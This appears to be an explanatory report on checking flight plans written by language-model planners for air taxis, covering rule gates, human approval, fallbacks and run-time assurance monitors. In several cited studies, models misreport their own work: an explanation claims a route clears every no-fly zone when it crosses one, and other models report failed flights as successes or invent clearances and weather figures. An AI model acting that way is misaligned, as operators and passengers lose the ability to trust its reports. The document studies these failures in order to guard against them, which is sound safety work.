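# Rule checks, human approval and fallback plans for language-model planners in urban air mobility

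## What is being proposed, and what would each check do?

Urban air mobility (UAM) means passenger and cargo flights within and around cities, mostly by electric aircraft at low altitude. The usual air taxi is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, without a runway. It operates from vertiports, where it lands, loads, charges and takes off. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), a planning document written with its subsidiary Wisk, describes typical flights as carrying four to six passengers 30 to 60 nautical miles, cruising at 110 to 120 knots between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground. These aircraft have little spare battery energy for hovering or changing route, so Boeing wants operators to reserve landing pads in advance.

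Boeing's design has no pilot on board. Software flies each aircraft, and a human supervisor in an operations centre on the ground oversees up to three aircraft. The supervisor can override an aircraft's actions but does not steer it.

Paid service has not begun. Nobody bought an eVTOL ticket in 2026, according to AIN's trade-press review *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), and no eVTOL yet holds a type certificate, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) design approval. Under an FAA pilot programme, electric and hybrid aircraft flew real routes in about a dozen states. Two electric airplanes carried a pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore in a relay, and an uncrewed cargo eVTOL flew demonstrations in Louisiana. Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) adds that two companies hold a market-survey certificate that lets them carry passengers. This is compatible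 with AIN's account, since passengers can fly without buying a fare. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that the two manufacturers have delayed their first passenger flights until that year. Dubai now aims to launch in the first half of 2027 with two aircraft, according to *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026).

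China is furthest along with pilotless flight. The manufacturer EHang counts more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). Its aircraft and operating company hold every certificate they need, yet the regulator has not approved ticket sales to the public in Hefei. EHang's chief executive blamed the delay on general caution after a serious accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*).

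### A language model as the planner

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns a request and current data into a flight plan or a sequence of commands. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for groups of small drones, uses a very simple one. Its software sends Google's Gemini model a prompt containing standing instructions (the number of drones, the direction of each axis, a minimum height of half a metre), the drones' current positions, and the operator's request, such as forming a triangle around the centre. The model returns a list of target coordinates, one set per drone, which ordinary code then parses. Parsing checks that the reply has the right form, but not that the drones can safely fly to those points. Safety matters more than form when passengers are aboard, because language models do write faulty plans.

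Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Air Mobility as a System of Systems*, proposed language-model planners for whole city journeys, on the ground and in the air. They favour a language model because it can handle messy input. A classical planner works from an explicit model of the possible states or from handwritten rules, and it cannot use a message such as "I'm running late". A language model can turn that message into a new schedule and revise a plan when the weather changes or an airspace closes.

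The proposed system consists of holons, units that run partly on their own but also belong to a larger unit, as an air taxi belongs to a fleet and the fleet to a city's transport. Each holon has a reasoning layer, where the language model writes plans; a communication layer, which converts plans into commands and carries data between holons; and a capabilities layer, which holds the services the vehicle or facility can provide.

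In the worked example, a passenger wants to go from X to Y. The request reaches a top-level supervisor holon, which consults two subordinate supervisors, one for a fleet of electric scooters and one for air taxis. A planner holon then divides the journey into a scooter ride to the nearest vertiport, an air taxi flight to the urban core and a second scooter ride to the destination. The language model breaks each leg into smaller tasks, turning the first ride into a series of street-level waypoints. Task holons carry out the legs and report progress. If something blocks the first scooter route, the system replans.

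The supervisor holon applies three gates to safety-critical decisions, such as airspace clearance. A gate is a check that a plan must pass before the system carries it out.

- The rule check compares the plan with aviation regulations, such as the FAA's.
- Feasibility confirmation uses live sensor feeds, such as those from collision-avoidance systems, to establish that the aircraft can physically fly the plan.
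- Human approval applies to high-risk actions, which operators review on a dashboard. If their approval is delayed, an automated fallback plan starts.

The checks catch different faults. A route can comply with every regulation and still be unflyable because a headwind has drained the battery or another aircraft occupies the pad. Conversely, sensors may find a clear path through a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates that the aircraft may not cross. Human approval is meant to catch what the rules and sensors both miss, such as a legal and flyable route over a crowd that gathered an hour ago.

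### What the proposal leaves open

Sadik and colleagues report no experiment. The journey from X to Y is a conceptual scenario, and they leave simulation, real-world testbeds and work with regulators for future work. Their statements that the design improves resilience and safety are therefore expectations. They acknowledge that language models add computation and delay, which matters because one of the gates has a time limit.

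The paper does not specify how long approval can take before it counts as delayed, or how to derive that limit from the aircraft's energy or position. It also does not define "high-risk", so a reader cannot tell which plans would reach the dashboard. The fallback plan is the least developed part. It starts when no person has answered, so nobody reviews it at that moment, and the paper does not state who or what checked it earlier, or whether it passes the first two gates.

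Another difficulty is which component performs the rule check. In the version of the architecture for air mobility, the reasoning layer, where the language model runs, handles both the passenger's request and "airspace compliance validation". The paper names no separate rule software. If the same model writes the plan and judges its legality, a misreading of an airspace boundary can pass through both steps uncorrected. *PEACE* (2026), a more recent language-model planner for drones, verifies safety constraints outside the planner, so a well-formed plan can still fail the check. Even with this separate check, the planner in *PEACE* gets its information about the scene only from one shared world model, and a run of bad snapshots in that model can produce a bad plan that the lower-level recovery mechanisms cannot correct.

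It is unclear how much the operator would actually decide. The paper gives operators the power to approve or override critical decisions, but it also describes replanning that keeps the service going "without requiring manual intervention". These statements can be reconciled for the paper's example of automatic replanning, a blocked scooter route, because rerouting a scooter doesn't need human approval. But the paper also wants holons to replan independently around battery limits and sudden no-fly zones, and those are flight decisions. How much the operator decides depends on what counts as high risk, which the paper doesn't define. If the definition is narrow, few decisions will need approval. If it is broad, operators will have many decisions to review, and the system will lose much of the automatic adaptation that the paper presents as its main advantage.

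Boeing's concept, which involves no language model, explicitly requires the supervisor to approve changes to a flight's plan except in two situations. If the radio link fails, the aircraft follows pre-programmed procedures, which may include a diversion. If a collision threatens, it carries out the avoidance manoeuvre at once. Boeing's document is also a plan for the future, with no operating record, but an engineer could build and test the rule as written.

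### The older idea: run-time assurance

Aviation faced a version of this problem long before language models, because complex control software may perform better than simple software even when no one can prove that it always behaves correctly. Run-time assurance addresses this by having a simple, trusted monitor limit the complex component and hand control to a trusted backup when necessary. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, date the standard pattern, the Simplex architecture, to 1998 and report that the computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, in which a sophisticated controller flies the aircraft and a second one, based on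 the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that earlier design.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an F-16 flight in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit voice warnings gave the altitude and then the command to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

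The warnings and the automatic recovery show the difference between a gate that only rejects plans and a monitor that switches to a backup. Rejecting a plan is enough on the ground, because the air taxi stays on its pad. In flight, the aircraft continues with its old plan, and if that plan has just become impossible, rejecting the new one does not make anyone safer. An in-flight gate therefore needs a backup that works from wherever the aircraft is at that moment.

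Hobbs and colleagues express this condition mathematically. They distinguish states that break no safety limit now from states out of which the backup can still keep every limit. Take a car heading for a wall at speed *v*, at distance *d*, with maximum braking *a*. It has not hit the wall as long as *d* is greater than zero. It can avoid the wall only if

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*).

At 100 miles per hour and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is about 125 metres, so a car 50 metres away will crash even though it has broken no limit. For a more complicated vehicle, it may be impossible to write such a formula, so the monitor simulates the backup instead. It computes where the proposed command would take the vehicle, then runs the backup from that point. It accepts the command only if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a condition the vehicle can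 maintain. For a vertical-take-off aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest coming to rest in a safe location; a fixed-wing aircraft might circle. An electric air taxi cannot circle for long, so in practice its backup has to end on a landing site, and the monitor has to track the remaining energy as part of the vehicle's state.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to error as the simulated recovery gets longer. This matters more for a diversion, which takes minutes, than for an F-16's pull-up, which takes seconds. They also caution that designers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

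The aviation industry has put the pattern into a standard, ASTM F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function, and ASTM, a standards body, offers the standard as an alternative to proving that function correct at design time. The complex function is surrounded by an input manager, which tests incoming data for consistency; a safety monitor; a switch; and one or more recovery functions. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain two requirements that apply directly to language-model planners. First, every operating point of the complex function must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe; where either is missing, designers must add it or forbid operation there. Second, the protective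 components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job would otherwise have required of it.

Those requirements make the gaps in Sadik and colleagues' proposal look more serious. A language model that validates its own plans is a complex function and cannot also serve as the monitor. An unchecked fallback does not qualify as a recovery function. The human approver fits the scheme only loosely. Under the standard, a person can serve as the complex function or as a recovery function, such as a pilot who takes back control, but someone whose consent the aircraft must wait for is neither. The monitor must also track the wait, since the aircraft uses energy throughout.

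Designers can verify the fallback before flight, as the classic pattern requires, or check its output during flight. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so even one that sometimes issues unsafe commands can be used. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system keeps the last backup path that passed the check and flies it if the next attempt fails. The software that does the checking must still be verified.

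Most run-time assurance guards against immediate physical dangers such as collision, but a planner's mistakes tend to show up later, for example when the battery runs low far from a pad. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the method to this kind of error in cars. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to finish its checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and keep within its remaining budget. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same general approach to language models in a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They would use the models as assistants that never control a vehicle directly. Other software would check the models' output wherever engineers can specify correctness, with a Simplex layer underneath during operation.

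### A vertiport closes in flight

In a hypothetical case, an air taxi is flying to a vertiport that closes before it arrives. The language-model planner proposes diverting to vertiport B, which is 4 minutes away on a route that crosses controlled airspace and needs a person's approval. The prepared fallback is vertiport A, 5 minutes away, and the aircraft may start that diversion without a new approval. After reserves, the battery has enough energy for 8 minutes of cruise. At 120 knots, or 2 nautical miles a minute, B is about 8 nautical miles away, A is about 10, and the aircraft can fly 16.

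The rule check has to establish whether this aircraft may enter that airspace and land at B, and on what conditions. Feasibility confirmation has to compare the 4 minutes with the energy left, given the wind, and check that B has a free pad and that no other traffic blocks the way. If the plan passes both checks, it goes to the remote supervisor, who may be watching two other aircraft. The air taxi keeps flying while the supervisor reads the plan.

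If the supervisor only refused B, the aircraft would still be bound for a closed vertiport, so A has to be available throughout. Storing A's coordinates is not enough, because a pad that was free before take-off may since have filled up, perhaps with other aircraft diverting from the same closure. When the first vertiport closes, the air taxi can reach A with energy to spare. If it keeps waiting, it will eventually be unable to reach A, without having broken any rule. The approval deadline is the latest moment at which the supervisor's answer is still useful, because after it the aircraft could no longer fly the fallback safely. If no answer has come by then, the aircraft turns for A.

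## How good are the flight plans that language models write?

The planner that proposed vertiport B might have written the whole route, coordinate by coordinate, or it might only have turned the news of the closure into a query for conventional route-planning software. The more of the plan the model writes itself, the more kinds of mistake the gates have to catch.

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, a position paper on uncrewed aircraft, order these jobs in five levels:

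1. Parser: the model extracts the start, the destination and any stops from a request. Conventional software does the rest.
2. Route planner: the model chooses the sequence of places to visit, such as which airport to refuel at.
3. Path planner: the model writes the waypoints between those places, including altitudes, so it needs to know the airspace rules.
4. Executor: the model also writes the take-off, landing and mission patterns, and controls the aircraft remotely.
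5. Autopilot: the model runs the flight through map, traffic and control services, and asks a person for help when the situation becomes complex.

A safety pilot watches the flight at every level up to Level 4. Yuan and colleagues kept their system, NELV, at Level 1 because they judged that general-purpose models could not yet do more. Sadik and colleagues' air taxi planner, which divides journeys into legs and writes waypoints, would work at Levels 2 and 3.

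Language models make errors even at Level 1. Yuan and colleagues tested eight fairly small open models on 300 dialogues from a public collection of service requests. The best model extracted 86.5% of the requested values correctly, against 41.1% for the best method without a language model. Xue, Verma and colleagues, in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, report 71% accuracy when models translated controllers' phrases into commands for BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. If the parser gets the destination wrong, conventional software will still compute a valid route to that destination.

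### FRAMe: air taxi routes around no-fly zones

*End-to-End LLM Flight Planning* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the test that comes closest to an air taxi planner. Its Level 3 system, FRAMe, gives a language model the coordinates of an origin, a destination, a permitted area and several no-fly zones, along with a plain-English preference for a short route, few waypoints or a wide distance from the zones. The model returns a list of waypoints and an explanation.

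No aircraft flew in the scenarios, which use a map of the Dallas–Fort Worth area with two, four or seven artificial no-fly zones. The routes are about 190 kilometres long, well beyond the 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres) at the top of Boeing's range. They also pass kilometres from the zones, a margin that a flight between city buildings could not keep.

FRAMe gives the model two aids: a memory that adds two earlier plans to the prompt, and a "coach" that reviews the new plan. A plan counts as valid if ordinary geometric code confirms that every waypoint lies in the permitted area, the route joins the right endpoints and no leg crosses a no-fly zone. OpenAI's o4-mini model then uses an image of the route to judge whether it follows the preference.

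| Planner | Valid plans, model alone | Valid plans, full FRAMe | 2 zones (full) | 4 zones (full) | 7 zones (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 55.6% | 52–60% | 52–60% | 52–60% |

A*, a classical algorithm that searches a grid for the shortest permitted path, produced valid plans every time.

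The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 225 plans per model and condition, 75 at each difficulty, so small differences mean little. The paper reports that retrieval without the coach lowered o3-mini's validity from 79.6% to 79.1% and attributes the drop to misleading examples, but the difference would be only one plan out of 225.

The memory also makes the task easier. It retrieves only plans for the identical problem, with the same endpoints and zones, and Tabrizian and colleagues seeded it with plans that had already passed the geometric checks. The model could often have copied a correct answer from its prompt. When an airspace closes without warning, the memory has no such plan to retrieve, so the "model alone" column is a better guide to how the model would perform.

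GPT-5.4 is the newest of the four models and did worst by far. The paper attributes this to weaker instruction-following, but it also contrasts GPT-5.4 with "the three reasoning models", which suggests GPT-5.4 ran without the long intermediate reasoning that the others use. If so, the low score may be due more to a setting than to the model itself. Either way, an operator who switches to a newer model cannot assume its plans will be better.

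The language models look stronger on preferences. Averaged over all scenarios, A* flew 189.9 kilometres and passed within 1.91 kilometres of a no-fly zone. DeepSeek-R1 with retrieved plans flew 196.6 kilometres and stayed 5.25 kilometres away, which is almost three times the clearance for 3.5% more distance. With the coach added, its clearance was 5.01 kilometres. These averages leave out the invalid plans. The comparison also favours the language models because A* was not set up to seek clearance. An engineer could change that by enlarging the zones before the search or adding a penalty for flying near them. The aids did not always help. When the operator asked for clearance, o3-mini's fell from 5.88 kilometres alone to 4.52 with the full system.

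### Does FRAMe stop an invalid plan?

The paper's published algorithm has no step that rejects a plan or sends it back for revision. It calls the planner once, runs the coach, collects any comments from the operator, stores the record and returns the waypoints whatever the coach's verdict. An invalid plan is therefore only flagged, although the paper's conclusion describes a coach that "gates both validity and preference alignment" and its results mention "coach-driven revisions". The coach may raise validity indirectly, since the retrieved examples include the coach's earlier reviews.

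In one of the paper's examples, the operator asked for the shortest route past four zones, and o4-mini added a waypoint just south of one zone's corner. The next leg cut through that zone, and by the printed coordinates the aircraft would have flown about 17 kilometres inside it. According to the model's explanation, the waypoint kept the route clear of every zone, so a person who read only the explanation would have had no reason to object. The coach marked the plan invalid and named the zone, but the example doesn't include a corrected route.

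The coach's geometric test could easily be turned into a gate, because the program already computes the result and would only need to block plans that fail. Out of 1,000 plans, the gate would have to stop about 62 from DeepSeek-R1 with the full system, or 164 from the same model alone. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 444 and 627. The planner's quality still matters because every gate misses some bad plans. If this one missed 1% of them, DeepSeek-R1 with the full system would produce fewer than one bad flight per 1,000 plans, and GPT-5.4 with the full system would produce more than four.

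Crossing a no-fly zone is also the easiest kind of error to catch. A short calculation can check whether a flight leg intersects a zone using only their coordinates, without a forecast or a judgement about what the operator wanted, though the map must be correct and current. Tabrizian and colleagues acknowledge that FRAMe's definition of a valid plan leaves out battery energy, other traffic, real weather and how sharply the aircraft can turn. Some of the 938 plans that passed might therefore still be unflyable.

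### Language models as air traffic controllers

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can give the right instruction at each moment of a flight. They transcribed the 36 turns of radio exchanges from a light aircraft's real sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. They then gave the pilot's transmissions, one at a time, to nine models that played the controller.

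The experiment varied how detailed the prompt was, from a one-line role to a long rulebook with worked examples, whether it included the full transcript of a different flight, and whether the models saw their own earlier replies or the real controller's. Three runs of every combination produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies. GPT-5.5, which was not among the nine models tested, graded 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. These were the ones most similar to the real controller's, so the grades reflect the models at their best.

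The models scored about 4.1 for callsign handling and for brevity, but only 2.1 for the operational correctness of their instructions. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score but reached only 2.86 on correctness. A human expert regraded 180 replies and gave correctness 3.79, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5, though the expert could see the machine's grades while scoring. Correctness was the lowest-scoring criterion in both sets of grades. Part of the weakness is due to missing information, since the models had no radar picture or live weather. But they still answered in convincing radio phraseology, which gives a supervisor less reason to check the instructions closely.

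Adding more rules to the prompt made the models' replies worse. With the longest rulebook, models started answering "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such reply made another more likely. Replacing the models' earlier replies in the history with the real controller's largely fixed this. Pasting regulations into a planner's prompt is therefore a poor substitute for checking the plan afterwards.

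### Older and newer tests

*Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) introduced the LLM Physical Safety Benchmark, which is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark covers four risks from model-written drone code: harm to people, harm to objects, attacks on infrastructure and breaches of FAA rules. More than 400 instructions test deliberate attacks, careless requests, illegal flights and ordinary tasks, and a simulator checks the resulting code for collisions. The models best at controlling drones tended to be the least safe. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 93.75% on ordinary tasks but only 12.5% on recognising and avoiding danger. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt raised the second score to 87.2%, but helped much less with requests that were unintentionally dangerous.

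All the models in that benchmark are long out of use, but newer models still do not reliably refuse commands to breach a geofence. In simulated flights in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), they refused 48 of 110 such commands and left the other 62 for separate software to block. In other trials in the same paper, they mistimed manoeuvres and reported failed flights as successes.

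The models in the FRAMe and controller studies also have successors, with GPT-5.5 replacing GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4 models replacing R1. In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the V4 models on 1,500 tasks for groups of simulated small drones. This setup is close to Level 4, because the model issues the commands itself, receives only what its drones can sense, and is not given the success criteria. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 63.6% of tasks in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 70.3% with software that made it plan, act in short steps and verify. A weaker model, doubao-2-pro, gained far more from the same software, rising from 30.6% to 57.9%.

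Completion rates varied widely by type of task. With the planning software, V4 Pro completed 98% of basic operations and 97% of deliveries, but only 75% of navigation tasks and 54% of tasks that required several drones to coordinate. Many failed attempts left out only one drone or one target. These figures cannot be compared with FRAMe's validity rates, because an incomplete task is not necessarily dangerous. They show that a stronger model narrows the gap without closing it, and that tasks get harder with more aircraft, which a busy city would have.

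Training a model for one narrow task is another way to get better results. Xue and colleagues took GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it by trial and error to steer one simulated aircraft past five others. Its success rate rose from 65.9% to as much as 96.1%. But the model only had to choose one of five heading changes, in two dimensions, after other software had detected the conflict.

### The errors a gate has to catch

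Some errors come from invented information. A planner may take a needless detour to avoid a restriction that does not exist, or rely on a clearance that nobody gave. In the controller study, models whose history contained the real controller's reports of wind and air pressure began to give such reports unprompted, with made-up values. A gate can catch invented figures only by tracing each figure back to its source, because the made-up ones also look plausible.

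A model can also misuse correct map data, as o4-mini did with the corner of the no-fly zone. Models that work from pictures may do worse. *MM-UAVBench* (2025), which tests models on images from low-flying drones, reports an average score of 54.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.4% for people. The model scored 82% on reading text in the images, slightly better than people, but only 38% on judging orientation, where people scored 82%. Newer models have superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the test used photographs instead of aviation charts. Still, exact coordinates are a safer input than a picture, and they let a geometric check use the same data as the planner.

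Plans that ignore energy or weather can still look perfect on a map. *UAVBench* (2025), a set of questions about drone scenarios, found that energy management and coordination between aircraft were hard for every model tested, and even the best scored below 80%. NELV shows how this can happen at Level 1. Its parser cannot rule out an airport closed in by a snowstorm, so the pilot has to remove it by hand. Catching these errors requires up-to-date measurements and a model of the aircraft's energy consumption.

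Plans that are legal but unwise are the hardest to define. In FRAMe, o4-mini was asked for as few waypoints as possible and routed the aircraft past seven zones with a single turn, within some tens of metres of the edge of the permitted area. The plan was valid and matched the preference, and FRAMe's own coach approved it, but a gust could have carried the aircraft out of the area. Tang and colleagues give a clearer case, an instruction to take off, fly above a car and land. Each step looks fine on its own, but the drone may land on the car. Rules can catch some of these plans once someone has thought of the problem, for instance by requiring a margin at every boundary. The person who approves the plan has to catch the rest.

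These checks can all miss a misunderstood request. If the parser extracts the wrong hospital, the route there may still be legal, flyable and sensible. Only someone who knows what the passenger asked for can notice the mistake, which is a good reason to show the passenger the extracted destination before take-off.

### Why use a language model at all?

The best reason to use language models is still the messy input Sadik and colleagues had in mind, since no programmer can list every possible message in advance. In Yuan and colleagues' test, every language model beat the best conventional extractor by at least 28 percentage points. The advantage was greatest for names, which people use to refer to places.

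There is much less evidence that models plan well when something unforeseen happens. FRAMe's zones never move. Its three preferences (distance, waypoints and clearance) are all quantities that a conventional planner can optimise. Tabrizian and colleagues chose them for that reason, so that they could score the results without human raters. The experiment therefore does not test the preferences for which a language model would be most useful.

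Conventional planners have a stronger record on geometry than language models. NELV's planner, which contains no language model, succeeded on 97.4% of 1,000 routes within Indiana and 97.7% of 1,000 across the United States, all computed rather than flown. Of the Indiana routes, 26 entered restricted airspace because the search could use only two free waypoints between airports and could not bend around narrow corridors. These rates are not comparable with FRAMe's, since NELV's tests used thousands of real airspace boundaries and FRAMe's used at most seven artificial zones. For a gate, it matters more that NELV's planner reports which limits its route still breaks, so the system can search again or pass the plan to the pilot. A language model may report that its route is clear when it crosses a no-fly zone, as o4-mini did.

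*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that assign and route drones, recommends that the language model interpret requests, look up rules and explain choices, while specialised software optimises the plan and guarantees that it is physically possible. For the closed vertiport, the model would turn the closure notice into a temporary restriction and the passenger's needs into priorities, and a conventional planner would compute the diversion. NELV's three demonstrations took between 0.2 and 2.2 seconds from request to trajectory, with less than 0.2 seconds of that in the language model, so speed is not an obstacle on the ground.

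This arrangement gives up some of what Sadik and colleagues wanted, because a parser with fixed fields discards whatever does not fit them. NELV's parser, for example, would drop the remark that a delivery is urgent medicine. Adding a field for urgency would fix that case, but the parser would still discard other unexpected remarks. Letting the model write the route avoids this loss but allows invalid plans like those FRAMe recorded.

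## Can software check a plan against aviation rules?

FRAMe's validity test checks one rule, staying out of no-fly zones, with a short calculation. An air taxi diverting to vertiport B must also keep an energy reserve, obey altitude limits, temporary restrictions and air traffic control, and comply with a general ban on reckless flying. Software can check some of these requirements with certainty but cannot settle others at all.

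### Which rules can software test?

The general US flight rules are in Part 91 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is published online as the eCFR. Some of these rules are defined by fixed numbers and shapes. Section 91.119 requires an aircraft over a congested area to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet horizontally, except for take-off and landing. Section 91.133 bans flight in a prohibited area without permission from the agency in charge of it.

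The required energy reserve is also a number. The eCFR's *Fuel requirements for flight in VFR conditions* (section 91.151) requires an airplane flying under visual flight rules (VFR) to begin its flight with enough fuel, given the wind and forecast weather, to reach the first intended landing point and then cruise for 30 minutes by day or 45 at night. For helicopters on commuter and on-demand flights, section 135.209 requires a 20-minute reserve. A program can compare a plan with any of these limits, but a person may need to define some of the terms first. For example, the regulations do not define "congested area", so the operator has to mark such areas on the map before the program can apply the 1,000-foot minimum.

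Other provisions are just as exact but depend on data that can change within the hour. Section 91.137 lets the FAA restrict the airspace around a disaster or another hazard by issuing a notice. Under the weather minima in Section 91.155, a visual flight in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, needs at least 3 statute miles of visibility and must stay clear of clouds. A program can easily compare a plan with the current notices and visibility once it has them.

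A program cannot tell from the route alone whether an aircraft has permission to fly it. Section 91.131 requires an aircraft to get clearance from air traffic control before entering Class B airspace. The program has to find a record of the controller's message and check that it covers this aircraft, airspace and time.

Finally, some rules call for judgement. Section 91.13 (*Careless or reckless operation* in the eCFR) bans flying in a "careless or reckless manner" that endangers other people's lives or property, but it sets no threshold. The pilots' association AOPA, in *Careless or Reckless Operation*, calls the section a catch-all that can support an FAA enforcement action independently of any specific regulation. A program can flag warning signs, such as a very small margin, but it cannot certify that a plan is not careless.

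### Testing the route to vertiport B

The simplest rule check uses only geometry and arithmetic. For example, an air taxi is at (0, 0) on a map marked in nautical miles, and vertiport B is at (8, 0). A temporary no-fly zone is a rectangle with corners at (3.5, −1.5), (4.5, −1.5), (4.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 0.5), and the operator requires a 0.3-nautical-mile margin around it. The planner proposes a straight line to B at 1,500 feet above the ground.

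To find out whether the route enters the zone, the program works out on which side of a line a point lies. For a line from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂) and a third point (*x*₃, *y*₃), it computes

*s* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)(*y*₃ − *y*₁) − (*y*₂ − *y*₁)(*x*₃ − *x*₁).

The sign of *s* shows which side of a line a point is on. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. In the test of the route against the zone's western edge, *s* is −12 and 4 at the ends of the edge, and 7 and −9 at the ends of the route. The signs differ in both pairs, so the route crosses the edge and enters the zone. The program repeats this test for every leg and every edge, and separately checks for legs that lie wholly inside a zone.

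Before checking the altitude, the program must convert it from height above ground to height above sea level. The planned altitude is 1,500 feet above ground, and the ground under the route rises to 400 feet, so the aircraft would reach 1,900 feet above sea level, which is under the 2,000-foot ceiling. A program that skipped the conversion and compared 1,500 with 2,000 would also pass the plan over a 600-foot hill, where the aircraft would be 100 feet above the ceiling.

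| Test | Comparison | Verdict | Reason returned to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zone | The leg crosses the western edge at (3.5, 0) | Fail | Leg 1 enters the temporary zone; go around it with a 0.3-mile margin |
| Ceiling | 1,900 feet against 2,000 | Pass | None |
| Energy | 4 minutes of cruise against 8 available after reserves | Pass | None |
| Clearance | No controller's message on record for this airspace | Fail | Request clearance; stay outside until it arrives |

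The gate rejects the plan, and the planner adds a waypoint at (4, 1). All four corners of the zone now lie on the same side of each leg, so neither leg touches it. The route passes 0.36 nautical miles from the nearest corner and takes 4.1 minutes. The clearance is still missing, and changing the route can't provide it. The system has to request it from air traffic control, which is a separate step from getting the remote supervisor's approval. The gate should then check the message log for the reply and ignore anything the planner writes about it, since planners sometimes invent clearances.

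*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes a feedback loop of this kind for drone programs written by language models. Each failed check records the stage, the outcome, the violation, the evidence and a suggested correction. The revised program starts again from the first check, because repairing one fault can introduce another. In simulation, drones completed 19 of 20 navigation tasks with the loop, compared with 11 under a system that learned from simulator feedback. *PEACE* also returns geofence breaches to its planner, but it simply resets an altitude outside the permitted band to the nearest limit.

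*AeroEval* also shows that checks must cover the route the aircraft will fly as well as the text of the plan. Of 293 programs for more complex missions, 103 passed every check on their code and apparent intent but failed later. When Astu and colleagues switched off the later check, delivery programs flew the aircraft into a building in 8 of 10 runs.

The loop is slow, however. One round took a median of 49 to 585 seconds, depending on the mission and excluding the simulated flight. That is acceptable before take-off but not for an air taxi with 8 minutes of usable energy. The geometric tests alone take a fraction of a second. If the map and code are correct, their results are also correct for every rule they encode, whichever model wrote the plan. Engineers can prove such short code correct without certifying the planner.

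### Rules about order and deadlines

Many rules concern what must happen before, during or after something else. Engineers can write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use three operators: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". A rule for the diversion might be

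G[0, 8] (*d* ≥ 0.3) ∧ G[0, 8] (inside *C* → cleared) ∧ F[0, 8] (landed),

where *d* is the distance to the no-fly zone, *C* is the controlled airspace, and the brackets give a time window in minutes. In words: for the next 8 minutes, the aircraft always stays at least 0.3 nautical miles from the zone; whenever it is inside *C*, it has a clearance; and at some point in those 8 minutes it lands.

Software can also compute the margin by which a route satisfies or breaks such a rule. For "always", it uses the margin at the worst moment of the flight, and for "eventually", the margin at the best moment. The direct line to B goes 0.5 nautical miles into the zone, so its margin on the first condition is −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. The revised route has a margin of 0.06, or about 120 metres. *AURORA* (2026), which turns natural-language requests into simulated missions for drones and ground vehicles, uses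 these signed margins for both verification and repair. A margin is more useful to a planner than a bare refusal because it shows how far the route has to move.

Ping and colleagues go further and compute the route from the formula. A language model translates the request, and an optimiser then searches for a path that satisfies it. If no such path exists, the solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The language model chooses whether to loosen the timing or the task condition, and the optimiser works out by how much. The system never loosens the constraints for no-fly zones and obstacles. For the air taxi, such a system could allow a later arrival but could not shrink the no-fly zone.

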